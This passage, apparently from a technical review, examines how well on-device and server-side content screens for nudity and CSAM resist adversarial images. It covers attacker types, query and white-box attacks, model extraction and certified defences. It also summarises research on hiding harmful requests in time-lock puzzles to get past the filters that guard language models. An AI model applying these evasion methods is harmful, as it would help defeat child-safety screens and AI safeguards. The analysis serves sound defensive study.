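# Robustness of on-device content classifiers to adversarially crafted media

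## How content screens work and who attacks them

A content screen is an automatic system that decides whether to flag, blur, block or report an image, a recording or a text. Social networks, messaging apps, storage services and phone makers use them to find nudity, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), terrorist propaganda, hate speech, fraud and copies of copyrighted material. An on-device screen runs its model on the user's phone or computer, while a server-side filter runs on the provider's machines and returns at most a decision or a score.

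Content screens make mistakes on ordinary material, and some people try to cause them. One method is to use an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it while people still see or hear the same content. Attackers usually aim for evasion, making prohibited content pass as permitted. Some instead want a forced match, in which the screen flags harmless content. This can be used to incriminate someone or overwhelm the people who review flagged items.

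Where a content screen runs matters for both how it works and who attacks it, since anyone who owns a phone with an on-device screen also has a copy of its model. Whether that makes on-device screens easier to defeat in practice depends on how the screen reaches its decisions and who is trying to defeat it.

### Matching against a list of known items

The simpler design looks for copies of items already identified. Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, explains that the technology converts harmful images into digital fingerprints, or hashes, and stores them in a database. Software then checks each new upload against the database for the same image or a similar version.

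Content screens match images using a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. The hashes that computers use to check whether a file arrived intact change completely when a single pixel changes, so they would miss a copy that someone had merely saved again at lower quality. To compute a perceptual hash, the software typically shrinks the picture, discards fine detail and records coarse features, such as which areas are lighter than their neighbours, as a string of ones and zeros. In newer systems, a neural network (a model that has learned from many example images) produces the code. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a study of how to harden such codes against evasion, calls them deep perceptual hashes.

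Next the software measures the distance between two codes. For codes made of bits, this is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. Suppose a listed image has the code 10110010. A re-saved copy has 10100010, which differs in one position, and an unrelated holiday photo has 01100111, which differs in five. The threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match. With a threshold of 2, the screen flags the copy but not the holiday photo. In general, it flags an image x if d(h(x), h(y)) ≤ T for at least one listed image y, where h is the hash, d the distance and T the threshold.

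Real codes are longer. If a code had 256 bits and each bit behaved like a coin flip, two unrelated images would differ in about 128 places, and a threshold of around 30 would make accidental matches extremely rare. Accidental matches are more common with real images, because pictures with large plain areas tend to resemble one another. A threshold that prevents most accidental matches also may not stop someone from building one deliberately. An attacker can evade the screen by moving an image's code more than T away from every listed code, or force a match by moving a harmless image's code within T of a listed one.

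The British Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, in *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), points out that hash matching lets a platform remove a match without anyone having to see it first. This also means that a forced match may go unnoticed until after the removal.

The design finds only content that is already on the list, so it suits material that is shared repeatedly. The UK government's explanatory memorandum, *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, recommends perceptual hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, so that victims need not report the same picture repeatedly. The people who want to defeat the design are often re-uploaders. *Double Down on Defense* gives the examples of a user who alters harmful content after a platform has removed it and someone who modifies a copyrighted image to get past copyright monitoring.

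### Classifying content that is on no list

A newly taken nude photo is not in any database, so a content screen needs a classifier to detect it. A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell one kind of content from another. The software turns the picture into a grid of numbers and passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic, using multipliers the model learned in training. The result is a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher for pictures that resemble the prohibited examples. If the score reaches a threshold, the screen acts.

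The choice of threshold is a trade between two kinds of error. Take an invented batch of 10,000 pictures, of which 100 contain nudity, and one classifier with three possible settings:

| Threshold | Nude pictures caught | Nude pictures missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97 | 3 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.80 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.95 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 88% |

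Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95, without changing the model, removes 485 false alarms and lets through 27 more nude pictures. At the lowest threshold, the classifier wrongly flags just 5% of harmless pictures, but these are so much more common than nude ones that only about one flag in six is right. That is acceptable for an operator that only blurs pictures, since the user can dismiss a false alarm with a tap, but not for one that reports people to the police.

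Raising a classifier's threshold never makes evasion harder and generally makes it easier, because any alteration that brings a nude picture's score below 0.50 also brings it below 0.95. It makes forced matches harder, because the attacker must raise a harmless picture's score further. In hash matching, these effects are reversed because a larger threshold flags more images. An operator who changes the threshold to make evasion harder therefore usually makes forced matches slightly easier, unless the model also improves.

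Phone makers acknowledge that their classifiers make errors. Google warns users that its nudity screen "isn't perfect" and may flag pictures without nudity or miss pictures with it.

### Where the screens run today

Apple has two on-device screens that use classifiers. One, Sensitive Content Warning, is for adults, who have to turn it on. According to Apple, it analyses photos and videos on the device and blurs those that might contain nudity or, starting with the iOS 27 generation of its software, gore and violence. On an iPhone it covers Messages, AirDrop, contact posters, FaceTime calls and video messages, shared albums, and photos the user picks to share in some third-party apps. The user can select "Show" to see a blurred picture anyway.

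Communication Safety is the version for children. Apple turns it on by default for users under 18 and applies it to what a child receives or is about to send. The phone blurs the picture, offers help and asks the child to confirm before going on. If the parents have set a passcode, a child under 13 needs it to view the picture. Other developers can build the same detection into their own apps through an Apple framework.

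Google's counterpart is SafetyCore, a shared system service for phones that run Android 9 or later. Google introduced it in October 2024 (The Hacker News, *Android SafetyCore*, 2025), and researchers have since attacked it successfully. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, it does nothing until an app asks it to classify something. The app that uses it now is Google Messages, which blurs nude pictures and warns people who receive, send or forward them. More apps may follow, although code in test versions of Android is not always released. In *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes*, Siddiqui (2026) found code in a test version of Android 17 that would connect SafetyCore to the Photo Picker, the panel through which many apps let users choose a picture.

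Apple and Google both keep the result on the phone. Apple isn't notified when its screen detects something, and Google's servers receive neither the content nor the classification. This protects privacy, but it also leaves the companies without a record of attacks. Someone could test ten thousand altered pictures on their own phone, and neither company would learn of it from the screen's results. The one exception is that a person who receives nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call can choose to report the sender, and the phone then sends the content to Apple for review.

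Server-side filters work on whatever reaches the provider in readable form. Large platforms run hash matching and classifiers on their own machines when a user uploads something. Smaller platforms can buy the service from a cloud company. The platform sends a picture to the company's servers and gets back a list of categories, often with a score for each. The cloud company keeps the model on its own servers, can limit the number of requests, and can search its logs for anyone who submits hundreds of slight variations of the same picture.

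UK regulation is quickly spreading server-side filters. Ofcom (2026) told platforms to adopt hash matching for illegal intimate images by 30 September 2026 or prove that their other systems curb such images. By late November, Ofcom had opened two investigations and was writing to more than 1,000 services about their obligations. Several services, including the pornography site xHamster, had already adopted hash matching.

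### Why screening is moving onto phones

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it. The provider's server cannot read the message it carries, so a filter there has no readable content to hash or classify. Screening must therefore happen on the sender's or recipient's device. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025), a paper on recent approaches to encryption, defines client-side scanning as analysis of content on the user's device before or during encryption, and compares it to having someone check your letters before you seal the envelope.

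Supporters of client-side scanning regard it as the only way to find CSAM on encrypted services, while security researchers and privacy campaigners argue that it breaks the promise of encryption (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it in 2022 after heavy criticism. European Union legislators have also had a long negotiation over scanning rules.

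The British government plans to block nudity on children's devices altogether. It began talks with Apple and Google on 8 June 2026 and gave them three months. In September it judged their commitments too weak and promised legislation. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out principles under which it must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images. The block must cover every feature of the device, including the camera and third-party apps. It must be on by default, and only an adult who passes a robust age check may turn it off.

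The government did not publish a bill with the announcement, and said it would reconsider if the companies built adequate protections themselves. Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026) reports that the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, nevertheless called legislation "almost certain". Apple replied that it had shared plans to strengthen Communication Safety, and Google said it was pleased with the progress, according to PetaPixel's *UK Plans World-First Law* (2026).

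A cross-party group of members of both Houses of Parliament wants to go further and require CSAM filters on all users' phones, including those of adults, according to the German article *Großbritannien plant verpflichtende Bildkontrolle auf Handys*. Software updates would add the filters to phones people already own. The proposal does not specify how reliable the detection would have to be or what should happen after a wrong decision.

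Ofcom's November 2026 measures concern server-side screening. On 16 November the online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid new and amended codes before Parliament, setting out measures that providers can take to meet their legal duties (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The codes extend hash matching for known CSAM to more services, including pornography sites, and add hash matching for terrorist material. They also recommend technology to detect previously unidentified CSAM, which in practice means a classifier. This measure applies to all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms, according to LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material*. Martin notes that it covers only content that users share publicly. Parliament has 40 days to object. If it does not, Ofcom may issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days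 later, probably in February 2027.

Ofcom declined to extend its rules to the phone itself because, as Martin quotes it, it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". For encrypted chats, its guidance lets a platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms supported by a British police report. A separate part of the Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages. The accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had announced no accredited tool. Ofcom also dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud, saying it had high confidence only in detection tools for CSAM images.

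### Three attackers with different problems

At least three kinds of people might want an on-device screen to fail, and they have very different means. People debating these screens often refer to them all as "the attacker", as if there were only one.

A sender may want to get a picture past the content screen on someone else's phone. The sender could be a stranger who sends unwanted nude pictures or an adult who is grooming a child. The sender cannot change the recipient's settings or software and controls only the picture, so an adversarial example is the natural tool. The recipient's phone normally does not show the sender whether the picture arrived blurred. But if the phone maker ships the same model to everybody, the sender can buy a similar phone and test altered pictures on it in private. The alteration then has to survive any compression the messaging app applies.

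A device owner defeating the screen on their own phone hardly counts as an attack under today's rules. Adults can leave Apple's and Google's warnings off. Google lets teenagers with unsupervised accounts turn the feature off in their account settings, and locks it on only for supervised users, whose parents control it. Anyone who sees a blurred picture can usually tap through the warning.

The British plan would turn many device owners into opponents of the screen, including 16-year-olds who want to send a picture and can't turn the screen off. Under the cross-party proposal, these opponents would also include adults who collect abuse material, and two such adults who exchange it willingly would each control one end of the conversation. A device owner may not need an adversarial example, which makes a screen give a wrong answer while it is running as intended. The owner can instead try to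 stop the screen from running or make the rest of the software ignore its answer. Siddiqui also observes that users could avoid a check in Android's Photo Picker by sending pictures as files.

Phone makers lock down their system software, and most teenagers could not tamper with it. For these users, a ready-made altered picture might well be easier. But someone who can tamper with the software has little reason to alter images, and a more accurate classifier does not stop them.

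The usual remedy for tampering is a check that the device's owner does not control. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) proposes a content screen that stops people from forwarding photographs of a display, and it considers an adversary who skips the detection step and injects image data straight into the messaging system. To prevent this, the server refuses to store or forward any image without a successful classification. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the server cannot see the image to classify it, so it would have to rely on a report that the check took place from a phone controlled by the person under suspicion.

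The third attacker wants a screen to flag somebody else, and the harm depends on what happens after a flag. On Apple's present screens, a forced match would blur a picture and annoy the recipient, since no alert leaves the device. If a flag led to a report or a ban, the victim could lose an account or face a police inquiry. Ofcom's new codes call for platforms to ban people who share CSAM, and Martin reports exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images, because someone might send CSAM to harass its recipient. Even a perfectly accurate screen would flag that kind of harassment, because the material is real. An attacker who instead forces a match with a harmless-looking picture does not have to handle illegal material, and the victim may save the picture without suspicion.

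### How much the attacker can see

Researchers sort attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and learned weights, and can use them to calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the score, then choose the changes that move it most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all.

In a query attack, one kind of black-box attack, the attacker submits many variants of an input and learns from the answers. More detailed answers make this faster. If the score falls from 0.91 to 0.89, the attacker knows that the last change helped, but if the picture just stays blurred, the attacker learns only that it has not yet crossed the threshold. A transfer attack needs no answers from the real screen during preparation. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and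 then uses it on the real one, hoping that the two models make similar mistakes.

Outsiders can normally mount only black-box attacks on a server-side filter. An on-device screen is open to query attacks that no server can count, and to white-box attacks if someone extracts the model from the phone in usable form. Only one person has to extract the model, and it can then be used against every later target. Per-target effort is the time, queries, money and risk of exposure that each item involves, plus that item's share of the effort of extracting the model. The extraction effort may be high for a person who wants to send a single picture and trivial for a group that sends thousands.

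The standard measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of correctly flagged inputs that the screen no longer flags after the attack. Suppose a screen flags 900 of 1,000 prohibited images, and after the attack it still flags 180 of those 900. The attack success rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. The rate excludes the 100 images that the screen missed before the attack, because the attack did not cause those misses. For forced matches, researchers can measure the share of harmless inputs that the screen flags after the attack.

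*Double Down on Defense* treats a low attack success rate as a sign of robustness only against the attacks and image changes tested. A screen that withstands blurring and cropping may still fail against an attacker who has its weights. The rate also depends on how much the researcher allowed the picture to change, since an attacker who may ruin the picture can evade almost any screen. Nor does the rate show how many attempts the attack needed. An 80% success rate could take one attempt per picture or 50,000, and only the first attack would be of much use against a server that counts requests.

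## What theory says about the attacker's effort

The number of attempts an attacker needs depends on how small a change can flip a classifier's decision and how hard that change is to find. Researchers have exact results on both for simple models, and looser results for the deep networks that content classifiers use.

### Why tiny changes add up

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Here each value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, or grey levels. The simplest classifier, a linear model, multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and flags the image if the sum is high enough. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative.

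An attacker who knows the weights can lower every value that has a positive weight by one grey level, and raise every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Few people would notice the difference. Each change lowers the sum by only about 0.00004, but together they lower it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. Classifiers commonly convert the sum s into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A picture with a sum of 3 scores 0.95. After the attack, its sum is −2.9 and its score is 0.05.

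Random noise of the same size barely changes the sum. If each value is equally likely to go up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The sum then moves by about √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or 0.015, which is 388 times less than under a deliberate change. A classifier can therefore handle grainy images well and still fail on a deliberately altered one.

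*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed this explanation and tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Because the images were small, the attack had fewer pixels to work with and had to change each by a quarter of the range from black to white. People could still read the digits easily.

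Having many inputs doesn't guarantee an adversarial example. If a linear model flags a picture when its weighted sum w·x is above zero, the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length |w·x|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A picture is therefore easy to flip if |w·x| is small compared with ‖w‖. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds the condition that the change must not make the picture harmless, because the model would then be right to change its answer. Such a change exists if the model's boundary is closer to the picture than the true boundary between harmful and harmless pictures. It can also exist when the model's boundary is further away, if the two boundaries run in clearly different directions.

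### Whether deep networks fail for the same reason

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear, because designers choose building blocks that behave almost linearly and are easy to train. If so, an attack that treats the network as linear should work. Such an attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Training the network on randomly noisy digits barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

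The success of this shortcut does not prove that linearity is the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for tracing exactly how a network's output changes along a straight line between two inputs. The output bent more often on the way to an adversarial example than in a random direction, the opposite of what the linear account predicts. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also cites experiments in which linear classifiers did not always have adversarial examples. The figure of 5.9 is best read as proof that having many inputs can be enough to cause the problem, not as a prediction of how far the classifier's score would move on a particular phone.

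Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that attacks work because pictures contain real but fragile patterns that models rely on and people can't see. They define a feature as any number f(x) that a model can compute from a picture x, such as how furry it looks. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a model picks up fragile features along with robust ones.

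To test whether adversarial alterations are meaningless noise, researchers took small pictures in ten classes and altered each one slightly so that a standard model assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the picture with that class, so a clear picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these pictures got 63.3% right when tested on ordinary pictures with correct labels, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, where the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong class, the new model still got 43.7% right. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the model could not have learned from them what a real cat looks like.

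This result would explain why transfer attacks work. If the fragile patterns exist in the data, two models trained on similar pictures will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on their relabelled pictures, and transfer attacks most often fooled the types that learned most from those pictures.

Fragile features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. To find such a bug, an attacker would need the model itself or many of its outputs. The more these bugs matter, the more an on-device classifier exposes to an attacker compared with a server-side filter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in general, arguing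 that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

Other researchers blame superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features overlap, so changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) links superposition to the fragile features, which a network drops when it is trained to resist attacks, leaving it fewer features to pack. A small phone model might have to pack its features more tightly than a large one, which would make it more vulnerable, but this is a guess.

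Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation based on the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard network with the same 150,528 input values, this set extends in over 130,000 dimensions, while natural pictures of one class vary in only about 20. A set that fills so much of the space passes close to every picture. Across 18 networks for small pictures, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250, compared with about 10 for natural pictures. If the same holds for nudity classifiers, harmless pictures lie close to the flagged set, and forcing a match may also take only a small change.

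None of these accounts has won general acceptance, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) acknowledges while arguing for its own.

### The cheapest item that passes

Researchers studied the attacker's effort before they studied adversarial images. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who has an ideal message and must change it to get past a filter. They give every possible message x a cost a(x) that rises with x's distance from the ideal. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among the messages that the filter lets through.

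The attacker does not know how the filter works but can submit any message and learn whether it passes. They start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if an attacker can always find a passing message that best serves the attacker's purpose, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description. Polynomial growth keeps the number of queries manageable for bigger filters, whereas exponential growth would soon make the attack impractical.

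Lowd and Meek (2005) proved that if a linear filter uses continuous features, such as brightness values, an attacker needs only polynomially many queries to evade it with changes as close to the smallest possible as desired. If each feature is simply present or absent, like a word in an email, even finding out whether a given word ever affects the decision is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still efficiently find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and can therefore defeat the filter without fully reconstructing it.

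Lowd and Meek tested the second method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the simulated attacker needed a median of 261,000 queries for one filter and 119,000 for the other. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the disguised messages came within 17% of the minimal cost. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

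The method was not designed to minimize queries, and an email provider could easily notice 119,000 test messages. A phone that classified ten pictures a second would process that many queries in a little over three hours without anyone counting them.

The proof for continuous features doesn't apply directly to images. In the proof, the attacker changes only the feature that gives the most effect per unit of effort, and changes it as far as necessary, but a pixel value can't go below 0 or above 1. In the linear example, changing one value all the way moves the sum by at most 0.01, so the attacker would have to change about 590 values completely to lower the sum by 5.9. This could take more or less effort than changing all 150,528 values by one grey level, depending on what the recipient would notice.

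### Learning the gradient from answers

To find the best small change to a deep network's input, an attacker wants the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much a slight change to each input value would affect the score. An attacker who has the model can get all 150,528 numbers with one backward pass through the network, which takes roughly as much computation as classifying a few pictures.

An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can estimate its gradient by changing one value in the picture at a time and recording how the score changes. For a picture with 150,528 values, this takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged picture. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of values because each query returns a single number and the gradient has one unknown per value. The gradient of a deep network also shifts as the picture changes, so the attacker may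 have to start again after each step.

In the worst case, no method can avoid needing more answers from the classifier as the number of gradient components grows. When the answers contain noise, *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) gives a minimum error proportional to √(d/T) for estimating a gradient with d components from T answers. Keeping the error constant when d doubles therefore takes at least twice as many answers. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that, for the related task of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, methods that use only function values converge at least √d times more slowly than methods that use gradients. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so they need about d times as many steps for the same accuracy.

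A server that adds random noise to its scores makes the attacker's task even harder. *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators* (2022) describes optimisation with and without noise as two very different problems, with much faster progress possible without it. *Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity* (2026) establishes the best possible rate in the number of queries but leaves open how exactly that rate depends on the number of inputs.

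These results are lower bounds for the hardest functions, and an attacker rarely needs the whole gradient. Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 random directions at right angles to one another. On average, the resulting gradient estimate has a cosine similarity with the true gradient of √(1,000/150,528), or about 0.08. A step in that direction is about 8% as effective as a white-box step of the same length and about 32 times as effective as a random one. Attackers can also exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to affect the output in similar ways, so measured query counts can be far below 150,529.

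*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of a scale defined by how many queries the attacker may make. With unlimited queries, an attacker can eventually learn everything about how the model decides. The paper's lower bound on the number of queries needed rises with the variety of decision boundaries that the classifier might have. A server can keep an attacker near the black-box end by limiting requests, but an on-device classifier cannot easily do so, even if its model is well encrypted.

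### Sharing a one-off cost

If an attacker spends effort F once to extract a model from a phone, and then effort c on each of N targets, the average effort per target is F/N + c.

In a hypothetical example, extracting an on-device model takes 200 hours, and altering each picture then takes 0.1 hours. Attacking a server-side filter takes 5 hours to set up and 3 hours per picture, because the attacker has to spread out the queries to avoid notice.

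| Number of pictures | On-device screen, hours per picture | Server-side filter, hours per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.10 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 20.10 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 2.10 | 3.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 3.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 3.00 |

The server-side filter takes less effort to attack for up to 67 pictures, and the on-device screen takes less from 68 onward. If the person who extracted the model publishes it, other attackers' fixed effort F falls to almost nothing, and the on-device screen takes them less effort from the first picture. An attacker can also skip the extraction and run a query attack on their own phone, which takes more effort per picture (c) than a white-box attack but almost no fixed effort.

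Updates help the defender because N includes only the targets that the attacker reaches before the phone maker replaces the model. If a new model arrives every month and the attacker has 50 pictures a month, the on-device attack takes 4.1 hours per picture and the server attack takes 3.1. The on-device figure assumes that each extraction is as hard as the first. If earlier work cuts the next extraction to 20 hours, the figure falls to 0.5 hours.

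Hours also leave out the risk of exposure, which is higher for an attacker who has to query a server.

### A change too small to work

Randomised smoothing guarantees that no sufficiently small change can flip a decision, even if the attacker has the whole model. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and chooses the most common result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how to calculate the certified radius, the size of change below which the decision is guaranteed to stay the same. Size is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the picture's values.

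Suppose the underlying classifier flags a fraction p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The noise on each value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An attacker then makes a change of length L to the picture. The classifier could be anything, so the guarantee must hold even for the one that loses the most flags from this change, among those that flag a fraction p of the noisy copies of the original picture.

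That worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the shift. Only the noise along the direction of the shift then matters, and that noise also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For the classifier to flag a fraction p of the copies, its boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28.

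The shift brings the picture closer to the boundary by L, so the classifier now flags a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ) of the copies. The majority holds as long as this is above one half, which means that the expression in brackets must be above zero. The decision is therefore safe for every L below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius R is about 0.32. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, this allows a change of 0.32/388 per value, or roughly a fifth of one grey level. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, but the guarantee also covers one-level changes to about 6,600 values, or 4% of them. The attack on the linear model changed every value by one level, so its total change has a length of 1.52, almost five times the radius.

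More noise gives a larger radius, but also hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. They also proved that nobody who knows only p and σ can certify a larger radius than the formula gives. They note that high-resolution pictures remain recognisable under stronger noise, which partly makes up for the radius being spread over more values.

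Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network and the software has to estimate it from repeated runs. If a screen flags all 100 noisy copies of a picture, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.933, which supports a radius of 0.375. A server can handle 100 runs per picture more easily than a phone that has to check each photo before showing it.

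The guarantee is valuable for an on-device screen because it does not depend on keeping the model secret. But it applies to wrong decisions as well as right ones, and it covers only changes that are small by this measure. Moving a picture a few pixels to the left can be a large change by that measure, even though a person would hardly notice it.

### Whether small models are at a disadvantage

Phone models have to be small and fast, and two theoretical results suggest that this could make them less robust. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that, for a broad class of models and data, fitting the training data both closely and smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting it closely, where d is the number of dimensions of the data. A fit is smooth if small changes to an input have only small effects on the output. The steepest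 slope of a model that fits its data closely is at least of the order of √(nd/p), where n is the number of training examples and p, unlike in the previous formula, is the number of parameters. If a phone model has a thousandth of a server model's parameters and both fit the same data, the lower bound on its steepest slope is about 32 times as high.

The law gives only a lower bound on steepness, so a large model can be just as steep as a small one. The requirement may also be much milder for real pictures. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the special assumptions about the data and derives a weaker lower bound, √(n/p), under which a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The law does not apply to a phone model that is too small to fit its training data closely.

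The second result comes from cryptography. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) considered a filter that checks each request to a large language model but has far less computing power than the model. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can make quickly but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

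Let t be the puzzle's time parameter. For some fixed ε between 0 and 1, a filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε can do barely better than guessing. A filter that is only ten times faster than the model may do better. The result also requires harmless prompts varied enough to hide a puzzle among them.

The proof assumes that using many computers at once cannot greatly speed up a long chain of squarings modulo the product of two secret primes. This assumption has held up for decades, but no one has proved it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, bases the result on both time-lock puzzles in general and one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It also reports that an attack inspired by the theory got past real filters more often than unmodified requests did.

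Ball and colleagues prove that some language models exist that no such filter can protect, though they concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates this finding by presenting it as a limit on every system of this kind.

The theorem does not apply to an on-device nudity screen, because the picture has to show nudity as soon as a person sees it, and a person cannot solve a time-lock puzzle by looking at it. Ball and colleagues point out that if harmful output is easy to recognise, a filter for it is trivial to build. Recognising nudity is not trivial for a small model, as adversarial examples demonstrate, but the difficulty comes from imperfect learning, not cryptography.

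The theory applies more closely to two willing adults who exchange abuse material. If they share a secret key, they can encrypt a picture before sending it, and a screen that checks only the file in transit receives data that looks random. A more powerful screen would not help. In a related theorem about models and users that share a key, Ball and colleagues rule out every filter that runs in polynomial time. A screen that checks pictures when the phone displays them would receive the decrypted picture, so where the screen runs in the software matters more here than its size. The closest match to the original theorem is a small text filter, on a phone or a server, that guards a much larger AI assistant.

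### What theory cannot settle

The formula for per-target effort is only as accurate as the values used for F and c, which no theorem supplies. F depends on how a phone maker stores its model and on who has already reverse-engineered it. For a server-side filter, c depends on how many queries the operator allows and how much each answer reveals. The lower bounds on queries apply to the hardest functions of a given kind, so a real classifier may be much easier to attack.

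Theory also cannot determine how closely an attacker's substitute model resembles the real one, which can only be measured by experiments on actual models. If the resemblance is strong, a server-side classifier loses much of the benefit of secrecy, and its advantage over an on-device classifier shrinks.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would still be useful later, but they left the question open. It matters for updates because replacing a model helps only if old attacks stop working on the new one. If fragile patterns in the data cause most adversarial examples, a new model trained on similar pictures may have many of the same weaknesses.

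## Experiments on image matching by perceptual hash

Only tests on real systems can show how many queries an attack needs and how much it must alter the picture. For image matching, researchers have concentrated on three perceptual hashes. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, Meta released PDQ in 2019, and Apple introduced NeuralHash in 2021 for a phone-scanning plan it later withdrew.

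### How the three hashes differ

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) outlines the steps of PDQ, whose algorithm Meta has published. PDQ converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. It keeps the strengths of 256 broad patterns and records a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for the rest. Screening systems compare the resulting 256-bit codes by Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ.

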